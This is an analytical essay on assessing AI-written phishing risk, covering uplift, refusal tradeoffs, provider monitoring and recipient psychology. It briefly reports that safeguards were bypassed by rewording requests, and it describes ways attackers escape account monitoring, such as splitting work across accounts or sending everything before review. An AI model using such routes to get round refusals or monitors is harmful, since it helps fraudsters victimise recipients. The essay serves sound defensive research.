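# AI-generated phishing: how threat assessments account for user behaviour

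## How phishing works and how AI models are tested for misuse

Phishing is a form of fraud in which an attacker sends a message that looks trustworthy to trick the recipient into giving up a password, money or access to a computer system. The practice dates from the 1990s. Since the early 2020s, attackers have also been able to use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to write fluent messages in seconds in most major languages. Some AI developers now list large-scale fraud among the misuses they watch for. Testing for it is difficult because a phishing message does no harm until someone believes it and acts on it, and the attack also depends on many other steps succeeding before and after that.

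In mass phishing campaigns, attackers send the same text to as many as millions of inboxes. In spear phishing, they tailor each message to its recipient, using facts about the person or their employer. Whaling targets people such as board members. Smishing uses text messages, vishing uses voice calls, and quishing uses QR codes. Conversational phishing takes place over several exchanges. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on phishing text from language models, divides the content into four parts: a pretext (the invented situation that gives the recipient a reason to take the message seriously), a requested action, pressure to comply (such as a deadline), and a link or other means of carrying out the action.

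### One campaign from target list to loss

In an invented example, attackers collect the email addresses of all 2,000 employees at a building-supplies wholesaler and send each of them a message in the name of the payroll office. The firm's mail filter stops 1,800 copies. Employees open 120 of the 200 that arrive, and 12 people click the link, which leads to a copy of the company's login page. Six enter their passwords, but four of their accounts have a second login check that the attackers cannot pass. Someone reports the message within the hour, and the IT department locks one of the two remaining accounts in time. The other belongs to an accounting clerk, and the attackers use it to divert one payment.

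This sequence is an attack chain, the steps from choosing a target to causing a loss. Any step can fail. The last column below shows where a language model could plausibly help. It overlaps with the list for phishing in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which includes realistic content, personalisation, automated infrastructure and volume.

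| Step | In the invented campaign | Depends mostly on | Where a language model could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Attackers gather 2,000 addresses | Attacker, and what the firm publishes | Sorting public facts about each person |
| Writing | One message in the payroll office's name | Attacker | Fluency, translation, personalisation |
| Delivery | Filter stops 1,800, 200 arrive | Technical defences | Volume: more messages for the same work |
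| Reading | Employees open 120 | Recipient | A subject that fits the recipient's job |
| Click | 12 people click | Recipient, then browser blocking | A more believable pretext |
| Password or payment | 6 give a password, 2 accounts open | Recipient, then login checks | Sustained dialogue with someone who hesitates |
| Use of stolen access | 1 diverted payment | Attacker, and the firm's response | Convincing follow-up messages |

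A click rate depends on its denominator. The same 12 clicks are 10% of messages opened, 6% of messages delivered and 0.6% of messages sent. A click also does not always lead to a loss. *Crave the Data* (Palmer, 2020), a security consultancy's study of 1,300 campaigns and more than 360,000 people, found that about half of those who clicked went on to supply credentials. That figure is old and comes from a vendor, but it is a rough guide to how many people stop after clicking.

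The invented campaign is modelled on a real one described in *Phishing attacks*, guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) first published in 2018. A financial company with around 4,000 employees received 1,800 emails that carried malware and posed as an urgent invoice. A filter recognised the malware and stopped 1,750 of them. Recipients clicked on 14 of the 50 that reached inboxes. In 13 of those cases, the malware failed to launch properly because the device was up to date. The malware infected one machine, but security staff caught it trying to contact its operator and cleaned the device within hours. Recipients reported 25 of the emails, some after clicking, and those reports were the first sign that anything had got past the filter.

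The emails in that case were well written, with good spelling and grammar, and contained no personal details. So a language model's fluency would have added little, though personalisation might have added something. Better writing would also have done nothing about the filter, which had spotted the malware, or about the updated devices. Had all 50 recipients clicked, the same failure rate would have left three or four infected machines. (One campaign is thin evidence for any rate, and an attacker who only wants passwords need not get malware past anything.)

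The NCSC concludes from cases like this that organisations rely too much on people spotting bad emails. It recommends four layers of defence, which *Phish for Thought*, a 2020 talk, matches to the stages of an attack. Care over what a firm publishes and email filters make it harder for attackers to research targets and deliver messages. Training and easy reporting help when a message arrives. Updated devices and second login checks limit the damage from a click, and a quick response limits what an attacker can do with access.

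### Two kinds of user

In NCSC's guidance, "users" are the employees who receive phishing emails, while in writing about AI safety, the "user" is usually the person typing requests into the model. In phishing, these two people have opposed interests, and an assessment described as accounting for user behaviour may cover only one of them.

The person operating the model has to want to commit fraud, get the model to cooperate, judge whether the result is any good, and supply what text cannot, such as a target list and a way to collect the money. A refusal test, which checks whether a model declines harmful requests, concerns only this person. The recipient can ignore the message, doubt it, ask a colleague about it, report it, or click. Most recipients don't know that a model was involved. The distinction between operator and recipient is somewhat less clear in conversational phishing, where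 the recipient may be exchanging messages with the model itself without having chosen to.

### Output, interaction and society

For generative AI, the idea that a safety evaluation should extend to people comes largely from two papers. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) applied a principle from safety engineering, that context determines whether a capability does harm. They proposed three levels of evaluation, which evaluators can work on at the same time.

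The first level, capability, covers what the system and its components do, which evaluators mostly judge from outputs. For phishing, that means whether a model will write a phishing message and how polished the result is. At the second level, human interaction, evaluators study the people who use a system or see what it produces. They can measure whether a would-be attacker gets further with the model than without it, and whether recipients act on the messages. The third level, systemic impact, covers effects on the economy, institutions and the natural environment. For phishing, these would be total losses to fraud or a decline in people's trust in email. Effects too small to detect in individual interactions can show up at this level, though Weidinger and colleagues warn that economies, institutions and environments are noisy and difficult to assess. They surveyed the evaluations that existed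 in October 2023 and found that most were at the first level.

In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argued that existing tests look at single responses, assume all users are alike, and measure what a model does but not how it affects people. Finding manipulative language in a response, for example, does not establish that it changed anyone's decision. They still saw a use for output tests. Once experiments with people have linked a feature of the text to an effect, evaluators can use that feature as an easily measured proxy.

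Phishing only partly fits the scheme used by Ibrahim and colleagues. They distinguish misuse, where the user sets out to hurt somebody else, from harm to the user, and they write mainly about harms that build up over repeated conversations. A phishing email is misuse, and it may do its harm in a single reading. But their argument about measuring impact also applies fairly easily to the email's recipient.

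*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked with a model instructed to use manipulative techniques. Others talked with a model that had a covert goal but no such instructions, and a control group read information cards. The researchers counted the manipulative cues in the model's messages and checked whether participants changed their beliefs or took actions with small real stakes. How often the model used these cues did not consistently predict whether it influenced participants. The studies did not test phishing, and the participants had signed up for a study, but the result is evidence against judging how persuasive a message will be from its text alone.

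A pilot at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests the same with much milder material. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes how five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested with preset prompts, with people trying to break the applications' rules, and with people using them in realistic settings. In the example scores from NIST (2025), where ten is the highest risk, a meal planner scored 6.30 on preset prompts, 3.39 under attack and 2.80 in realistic use. An application meant to withhold television spoilers became riskier across the same three tests, scoring 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29. The scores for the two tests with people also include the testers' own impressions, so they are not fully comparable with the preset-prompt scores. On the annotators' labels alone, the meal planner's risk score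 was still lower in realistic use (3.56) than on preset prompts, and the television application's was still higher (3.58), though its highest score, 3.75, came under attack. NIST published a planning manual for such evaluations in September 2026.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI risks for policymakers, cites both founding papers, but practice has changed more slowly. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most valued research with human participants, but such work remains rare, which the researchers blamed mainly on a lack of time, funding and access to participants. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) is, by its own account, the first large-scale analysis of how societal-level evaluations of AI are reported.

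For phishing, the first two levels are also far apart, and some evidence falls between them. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people how convincing they found personalised phishing messages and what they would do about them. Participants knew that the messages were simulated, so their answers are evidence of how recipients judge phishing when forewarned. The researchers state that they did not design the study to estimate how often real phishing succeeds.

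### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with AI than the same attacker would do without it. Nobody can observe the same attack both ways, so researchers compare groups. In studies of chemical and biological misuse, one group typically gets AI tools and the other gets only basic internet access, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). If people in the second group use a chatbot at home, the study will tend to understate the uplift. These studies can also require extensive recruitment. For one of them, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), recruiters invited over 7,000 people to get 527 usable teams.

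Organisations use the term "uplift" in more ways than its definition suggests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND, a US research institute, counts any gain in human performance from AI as uplift, while the UK's AI Safety Institute applies the term to harmful tasks and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. Developers also use the term in their safety policies. Jackson and colleagues quote Microsoft on "meaningful uplift" to less skilled attackers and Amazon on "material uplift" beyond what public tools already provide (the comparison behind the idea of marginal risk). They criticise many such thresholds for being based only on capability tests.

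If a share p₀ of an attacker's attempts succeed without AI and a share p₁ succeed with it, the difference is p₁ − p₀ and the ratio is p₁ / p₀. Suppose a language model doubles the clicks in the invented campaign, and every later step fails at the same rate as before.

| What one counts | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 200 delivered messages | 12 (6%) | 24 (12%) | 2 | 6 percentage points |
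| Losses per 2,000 messages sent | 1 (0.05%) | 2 (0.1%) | 2 | 0.05 percentage points |
| Clicks per 200 delivered, in a campaign that already works well | 80 (40%) | 100 (50%) | 1.25 | 10 percentage points |

AI doubles the attacker's success in the first two rows, but in the second that means only one more loss in 2,000 messages. The third row has the smallest ratio and the largest difference. Medical researchers have long faced the same problem, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting clinical trials, recommends reporting both the ratio and the difference whenever an outcome is yes or no. A related guideline, *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, explains that a ratio alone can lead readers to overrate an effect when the outcome is rare, but that ratios tend to vary less than differences when the starting risk changes. This matters when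 applying a result from one workplace to another.

Even a difference of 0.05 percentage points in the success rate means 5,000 additional losses over ten million messages. A model can also provide uplift by increasing volume. If it lets attackers send 20,000 messages of the same quality instead of 2,000, expected losses rise from one to ten while the success rate stays the same. A study that shows each participant one message cannot measure this effect.

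Measured uplift also depends on which users are counted. Suppose AI raises a beginner's victims from one a month to four, and an organised gang's from 400 to 480. The beginner's ratio is 4 and the gang's is 1.2, but the gang accounts for 80 of the 83 additional victims. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes the equivalent argument about biological weapons, where well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms but more in absolute terms. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users.

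## The argument that safety cannot be read off the model

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay against the idea that developers can prevent misuse by working on the model alone. Phishing was their first example. In small tests of their own, they had found that language models could write persuasive emails tailored to a particular person from public information, so they did not dispute the capability. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

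1. The text of a phishing email can be identical to that of an ordinary email. Plenty of real messages mention a deadline and ask the reader to open a link.
2. What makes the email phishing is the page behind the link, the attachment, or the sender's purpose.
3. The model that writes the email has access to none of these.
4. So the only way to make a model refuse every phishing request is to make it refuse to write emails, which would also stop marketers and other legitimate users.

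*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, extends the argument to the whole attack chain. Scanning public profiles, choosing targets and writing a personalised message are all ordinary tasks. The harm comes from combining them, and only the attacker's software contains the information about how they fit together.

The third point does not always hold, because an attacker who needs a fake website can ask a model to build that too. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) takes up this case, and notes that much of the earlier research looked only at messages. A request to copy a bank's login page gives a model far more to go on than a request for an email. (The attacker can still get the page elsewhere and use the model only for the writing.)

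The first point is true of some emails and not of others. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) tested four language models on phishing emails. The models often detected malicious intent even when it was not obvious, though people were often slightly more accurate, so the text carries some information. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, an article on the website Schneier on Security, describes intention as the only real difference between phishing and legitimate email, but concludes that detection is difficult rather than impossible. The article's early test used 20 phishing emails and four legitimate ones, which is too few legitimate emails to estimate how often a model would wrongly flag ordinary mail. The fourth point depends on that rate.

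Even a fairly good detector would refuse more legitimate users than phishers if phishers were rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests for an email comes from a phisher, and that a model recognises 90% of those but wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would refuse 90 from phishers and 999 from legitimate users, so about eleven in twelve refusals would be mistakes. The fourth point is too strong as stated, because the model would still write nearly all ordinary emails, but the problem it describes is real.

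### Exceptions and recommendations

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, including content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They first listed non-consensual intimate imagery too, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person shown has consented. Developers can only block all nudity, which many do, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider that tradeoff worthwhile.

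The correction appears in a footnote, but it changes the argument. If a blanket refusal can be worthwhile even when the model lacks the context, then whether to refuse depends on how much legitimate use the refusal would block. Refusing to write any email would block far too much, while refusing to pose as a named bank and ask its customers for passwords would block very little.

One of the essay's four closing recommendations is that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and blocklists of malicious web addresses. If the defences are there, it may not matter much for safety whether a developer releases a model openly or keeps it on its own servers. The essay also recommends that anyone assessing a model estimate its marginal risk.

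Narayanan and Kapoor's other two recommendations are about red teaming, in which testers play the attacker to find out what a system makes possible. Red teams will always find that a model can be misused, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have them give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, such as automating everything from reading profiles to taking over an account and hiding the traces. They also want third parties to lead this work, because developers have a reason not to look for the most powerful attacks. A developer that did might find a misuse it cannot prevent, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway. They add that outsiders need scrutiny too, because a small number of funders had paid for much of the evidence on AI and biological weapons.

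### Three requests

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. O'Keefe considers blanket statements that exclude either unhelpful. *Position* (2026) similarly argues for combining controls on training data, the model itself, and its inputs and outputs, because each fails in its own way when used alone.

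The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that aligning models is not useless, and a year later they granted that it can deter casual attackers. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much the model can contribute, which varies with the request.

If someone asks for an email posing as a bank and says the aim is to steal passwords, the model needs no more context, and refusing would affect few legitimate users other than firms that run phishing drills for staff. O'Keefe's view fits this case better. The benefit of refusing is harder to estimate, because the attacker can ask again without mentioning the aim. In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023), Julian Hazell got past the safeguards of the time with basic rewording. Refusal will stop attackers who are careless or easily discouraged, but a refusal test does not measure how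 many people give up afterwards.

Suppose someone requests a short, urgent email from a payroll office, asking staff to update their details through a link. Either a payroll clerk or a fraudster could send it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies in full. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving the safeguard hard-to-fake facts about the user, such as a verified employer or an identity check. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that giving a model extensive access to users' personal information would create new opportunities to steal it. Verifying an employer requires much less information and would help in many cases, but it would not reveal where the link leads or whether someone had taken over the clerk's account.

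Hazell's experiment is an example of a series that is suspicious only as a whole. Hazell had models write spear phishing emails to more than 600 British Members of Parliament, but did not test them on any recipients. The samples in the paper pose as letters from constituents. A reviewer who read one of them would see a voter writing to an MP, and would need the account's full history to see that one customer had compiled biographies of hundreds of MPs and then written to them under invented names.

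Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that the provider of a closed model can review an account's past activity, which they call a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model. An analyst may have hundreds of queries to examine instead of one, can take time over them, and can treat an attack that has already happened as evidence of intent. The prospect of suspension or prosecution may also deter some attackers.

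Anthropic built a system of this kind for a tool that lets its Claude models operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model first summarises each interaction and then condenses those summaries, typically for a single user, into a report on the overall pattern. The report cites particular interactions and grades the potential harm. If a human reviewer agrees that the pattern looks suspicious, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and the company can then warn or ban the user. Anthropic built the system because harmful and harmless requests can look the same, as they can with phishing. Someone who has Claude click a button on a website, for example, may be testing the site or defrauding its advertisers.

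Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. These figures measure only the quality of the summaries, so the share of abusive accounts the system catches could be much lower. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour the team had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam.

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that language models monitoring the actions of such agents were right only 77% of the time on average, and that summarising in stages improved performance by up to 13%. This was significantly harder than monitoring a chatbot's unsafe responses. The study did not test long account histories, which give a monitor more evidence, so it does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but a task that is "far easier" may still be difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in their essay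 that there was no reliable evidence on how well monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little. Providers have since reported misuse that they detected, but these reports leave out whatever they missed.

Monitoring also has gaps that better analysis would not close. An attacker may send every email before anyone reviews the account, or spread the work over several accounts. With an open model, which people can download and run on their own computers, the developer has no history to review. Hazell thought controlled access was still worthwhile as long as closed models had a clear lead over open ones. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan put that lead at a few months at most. Even a longer lead might not help much against phishing, since the best models of 2023 could already write plausible phishing emails.

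### The marginal risk framework applied to spear phishing

The essay's second recommendation refers to a framework that its authors had just published with 23 others in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The framework, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, is for assessing how much risk open models add beyond what attackers can already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. The paper uses the framework's six steps to grade one study for each of seven kinds of misuse, including Hazell's on spear phishing.

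| Step | For spear phishing | Rating of Hazell (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Low-skilled attackers leave the writing of personalised emails to a model | Clear |
| Existing risk | Harm from spear phishing without the model | Partial: examples of past attacks, but no wider estimate of harm |
| Existing defences | Email filters, protections in browsers and operating systems | Absent: mentions some, with little on how well they work |
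| Evidence of marginal risk | Additional harm with the model, given those defences | Absent |
| Ease of defending against new risk | Whether filters can adapt, perhaps with AI of their own | Partial: discusses AI-based filtering, but not whether further defences are needed |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Whether existing defences will fail, and whether writing was expensive before AI | Absent |

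Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that these studies could not show an increased risk on their own, but that this did not make them flawed. The rating is also a little unfair to Hazell's paper, which is mostly about closed models and only briefly tests one open model. Judged superficially, the open model's email was about as good as one from GPT-3.5, though its quality varied more.

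Hazell did provide evidence on cost. Generating an email with GPT-3.5 cost less than a cent, and Claude could write 1,000 of them for $10 in under two hours. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and carried out the main steps in a few hours. Attackers who personalise messages by hand have to concentrate on the richest or most powerful targets. If each message costs almost nothing, attackers can target many more people, which would be uplift through volume.

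A threat assessment still needs a baseline. Hazell mentions an earlier system, SNAP_R, which produced phishing tweets six times faster than a person, with a similar click rate in a small experiment. So part of the speed advantage predates modern language models, although SNAP_R took considerable expertise to develop and could write only basic tweets.

Later experiments added recipients and a comparison group, the main things Hazell's study lacked. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* tested emails on 112 recruited participants. Generic phishing emails had a click rate of 19–28%, compared with 30–44% for emails written by GPT. The rate was 69–79% for emails based on the V-Triad, a set of rules for designing phishing emails by hand, and 43–81% for emails that combined GPT and the V-Triad. GPT's emails thus did moderately better than generic ones and much worse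 than those written with a skilled human method. The groups were small, so I would not read much into the exact figures.

*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which model-written emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation worked about as well as those written by communications professionals. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) compares fully automated campaigns with human-written and AI-assisted ones. It also tests whether models can detect phishing without flagging too much ordinary mail, which is relevant to the framework's step about new defences.

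These experiments provide some of the missing evidence on marginal risk, at least for clicks. However, they compare AI with human writers, whereas Kapoor and colleagues asked about open models. The baseline can change the answer considerably. If each new model brings attackers 5% more victims than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but ten releases together increase the number of victims by 63%.

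Kapoor and colleagues also note that their framework does not weigh a model's risks against its benefits and cannot cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of. Another difficulty for phishing is that none of the six steps is specifically about the recipient. An assessor could count a sceptical employee as an existing defence, but could also complete every step without considering employees.

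### Whether filters are the best defence

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a marketer and a fraudster type the same words, a safeguard that depends only on those words must treat them alike. This follows without data, but measurement is needed to find out how often their requests are the same, how many legitimate users a refusal would affect, and how many attackers it would stop.

The claim that scanners and blocklists are the best defence against phishing also depends on measurement, but the 2024 essay gives no figures for it. It says only that these tools have improved over a couple of decades and are now "pretty good".

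Filters are likely to do better at stopping phishing than the model that writes the email, because they have more information. Cloudflare, a company that sells email security, describes a filter that considers the text, the sender's reputation, the behaviour of links and past activity. A filter's mistakes can also be less disruptive. Hazell cites a Google system that delays suspicious messages for further checks, which inconveniences a legitimate sender less than a refusal would. A filter that recognises malware, as in the NCSC's case, can stop an email however well it is written.

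Spear phishing is harder to filter in some respects. A blocklist can include a web address only after someone has identified it, and an attacker may set up a new page for a single victim. An email sent from a colleague's stolen account benefits from that colleague's good reputation. In a field experiment on university employees, the spam filter failed to stop AI-written phishing. These problems do not make refusal the better defence, but to show that filters are better, researchers would have to compare the losses that filters and refusal prevent, including what happens when a message reaches someone's inbox.

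## How people judge a message and decide to act

When a phishing message gets past the filters, the recipient has to pick it out from ordinary mail. Psychologists often describe tasks like this with signal detection theory. The theory separates two things that a click rate combines: how well someone can tell phishing from legitimate mail, and how suspicious they have to be before they treat a message as phishing.

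### Sensitivity and the criterion

In this model, every message arouses some suspicion. Phishing messages usually arouse more than honest ones, but the two groups overlap because some real invoices look odd and some fake ones look routine. The simplest version assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the mathematics goes back to Gauss's work on errors in physical measurement, which gave psychologists a natural way to describe internal signals they cannot observe directly.

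Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the recipient can only guess. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the recipient stops trusting a message. If honest mail averages zero and the criterion is k, then:

- share of honest mail wrongly distrusted = 1 − Φ(k)
- share of phishing missed = Φ(k − d′)

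Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Researchers need both phishing and safe emails to estimate d′, a measure of how well people tell them apart. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* used 40 phishing and safe emails, which participants rated on a four-point scale from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". Suppose one participant flags 80% of the phishing emails and 25% of the safe ones, and another flags 95% and 55%. Both have a d′ of about 1.5, so the second catches more phishing only because they are more inclined to flag any email, including more than half of the safe ones.

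### What better writing would cost the recipient

A recipient who wrongly distrusts 5% of honest mail has a criterion of about 1.645. With a d′ of 2.5, they miss about 20% of phishing. If attackers send better-written messages that arouse less suspicion, and d′ falls to 2.0 (a drop invented for illustration), the same recipient misses about 36% despite being just as careful.

Recipients can get back to missing only 20% of phishing messages by being more cautious, which means lowering the criterion to about 1.145, but they will then wrongly distrust about 13% of honest mail. Someone who receives 1,000 honest messages and ten phishing messages would distrust 76 more honest messages to catch one or two more phishing messages, or about 46 for each one caught. That does little harm compared with a diverted payment if distrust means a one-minute phone call, but it may do much more if distrust means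 deleting customers' orders.

In *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, Canfield and Fischhoff (2018) concluded from a cost-benefit analysis that changing how readily people trust messages had a greater net benefit than improving their ability to tell phishing messages from legitimate ones. That conclusion may not hold in a workplace where false alarms are expensive.

The same drop in d′ also affects trusting and wary recipients differently.

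| Honest mail wrongly distrusted | Phishing missed at d′ = 2.5 | Phishing missed at d′ = 2.0 | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43.1% | 62.8% | 1.5 | 19.7 percentage points |
| 5% | 19.6% | 36.1% | 1.8 | 16.5 percentage points |
| 20% | 4.9% | 12.3% | 2.5 | 7.5 percentage points |

AI-written phishing causes the largest proportional increase in missed messages among wary recipients, but the largest absolute increase among trusting ones. Two studies of the same AI-written emails could therefore report quite different uplift just because one recruited more suspicious people.

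### Judging and acting

Casey Canfield, Baruch Fischhoff and Alex Davis applied signal detection theory to phishing in a 2016 study. *Better beware* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2019) describes the main experiment, in which 152 people recruited online read a cartoon about how to spot phishing, then played an office worker and went through her email. Apart from two messages that tested their attention, half of the 38 emails were phishing. For each one, participants said whether it was phishing and what they would do with it, such as click the link, reply, delete it or report it as spam. They also rated their confidence and how bad the consequences would be if they fell for a phishing email.

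*Gone phishin' (2016)*, a news release from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that participants correctly identified just over half of the phishing emails but would have clicked on only about a quarter of the phishing links. The two results can differ because someone who is unsure about an email can leave its link alone without deciding whether the email is phishing.

Canfield attributed the better figure for acting to general caution combined with a poor ability to detect phishing. Participants may have left many legitimate links unclicked too, so the figure does not mean that they were better at telling phishing from legitimate mail when they had to act. A threat assessor who used the judging result as the chance of a click would estimate almost twice the risk of one who used the acting result, from the same people and the same emails.

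Participants were more cautious when they were unsure of their answers and when they expected serious consequences, but they were often overconfident. In their later analysis, which added a second group of 98 people, Canfield and colleagues found that people were consistently overconfident about phishing emails. For honest emails, they found that confidence was a reasonable guide to accuracy, except when people were completely certain. If polished writing makes recipients surer of themselves, it could reduce the caution that protected participants in the acting task, though the study did not test this.

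### Habit, memory and rarity

Signal detection theory assumes that the recipient evaluates the message. The suspicion, cognition and automaticity model, developed by Arun Vishwanath and colleagues, also covers people who don't. In this model, someone can think about a phishing message, carefully or superficially, and fall for it without becoming suspicious. They can also click out of habit, for example while clearing their inbox on the way to a meeting. Beliefs about online risk affect how carefully someone thinks about a message, and weak control over their own email use strengthens the habit.

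Whether people read a message properly before clicking matters for estimates of uplift. Someone who clicks before reading properly would probably have clicked on a badly written version too, so a language model's prose adds little. Better prose should matter most for people who read the message and would otherwise have noticed something wrong.

*Many phish in the 𝒞* raises two related objections to how researchers have applied signal detection theory to phishing. The first is that they assume each person always makes decisions in the same way, although the same accountant may be methodical in the morning and hurried at five o'clock. The second is that they combine several kinds of persuasion, including appeals to emotion and intuition, into the single number d′. A message that frightens the recipient and one that imitates a routine request could lower d′ equally, but an employer would need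 different defences against them.

In another approach, instance-based learning, a recipient compares a new message with similar ones they remember and expects it to turn out the same way, with recent and frequent experiences counting most. If the last 50 shared documents from colleagues were harmless, the next one will seem harmless too. A phishing message that fits the recipient's working life will therefore seem safer. In the SpearSim experiment, cited in *Engineered Persuasion*, people who received more information about their targets wrote messages that deceived more of them. Short-term memory effects also matter in tests, and *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)* (Hakim, Ebner and colleagues, 2020) models how the emails a participant has just seen influence their next rating.

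Memory also helps explain why people tend to miss phishing more often when it is rare. Researchers have found the same effect in simulated baggage screening, where people miss more weapons when few bags contain one. In signal detection theory, part of this can be a sensible response to the odds. The criterion that produces the fewest errors overall is

k = d′/2 + ln(H/P)/d′

where H/P is the number of honest messages for each phishing message. With d′ = 2 and equal numbers of each, the best criterion is 1, and the recipient misses 16% of phishing. If only one message in 100 is phishing, the best criterion rises to about 3.3, and the recipient misses 90%. They make few mistakes overall because they trust nearly everything. This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If missing a phishing message were 99 times as costly as distrusting an honest one, the best criterion would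 go back to 1.

Half the emails in the 2016 study by Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis were phishing, a much higher share than most people receive, so the study may overstate how much phishing people catch at work. Telling some participants how common phishing was made no clear difference. But all participants saw the same mix of emails, and being told a percentage is different from getting months of harmless mail. If AI lets attackers send far more messages, recipients may see phishing more often and become harder to fool, which gives attackers a reason to limit how much they send.

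### Who wrote the text message

In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024; final version August 2026) compared text messages written by GPT-4 with messages written by students at Brigham Young University. Twenty-five participants supplied details about their job, their hobbies and something they had posted about on social media. For each participant, the researchers selected six messages by GPT-4 and six by students, all written from the same brief instructions. Participants ranked the 12 printed messages from most to least likely to make them click, and marked the point above which they would intend to click. The researchers did not tell them at first that the messages were simulated phishing.

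Participants placed 28.0% of GPT-4's messages above that point, compared with 21.3% of the students' messages. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 percentage points in the students' favour to 16.3 in GPT-4's, so the study does not establish whether either set was more convincing. GPT-4's messages were 41% longer on average. After the researchers accounted for length and topic, the estimated difference was smaller and still uncertain.

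A message's topic made a clearer difference than whether GPT-4 or a person wrote it. Participants said they would click on 38% of messages about their jobs, 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those based on social media posts. Choosing a suitable pretext, which a human attacker can also do, may therefore have mattered more than using GPT-4 to write the message.

When asked which messages AI had written, participants were right 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Three participants took emojis as a sign of a human author, although emojis appeared in 66% of GPT-4's messages and 2% of the students'. This result doesn't measure how well people detect fraud, because someone who can't tell who wrote a message can still refuse to open its link, as participants said they would for about three-quarters of these messages.

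Press coverage was less cautious. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reported that AI matched or outperformed humans at getting clicks in 80% of cases. In the final paper, GPT-4's messages did better with 12 participants and the students' with seven, with six ties. Counting ties, GPT-4 matched or beat the students with 72% of participants, while the students matched or beat GPT-4 with 52%.

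The study compared an early model with beginners. The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) says the study started about three years earlier, and current models are much more capable. The students had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages, though the researchers discarded about a third of their submissions for poor quality or other reasons. So the study provides little evidence of how a current model would compare with a professional fraudster.

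### Four levels of workplace detail

*Engineered Persuasion*, by much of the same team, used GPT-4o to write all the phishing emails and varied how much detail the model was given. It wrote eight emails for each of 180 working adults in the US, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

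| Information given to the model | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the highest level of detail differed clearly from the lowest in how many people said they would open the link. Extra detail did not always help the attacker. One participant became suspicious of an email about lesson plans because they never wrote any, and others said their employer would have called or used a chat app. An attacker may know a colleague's name but not how that colleague normally gets in touch.

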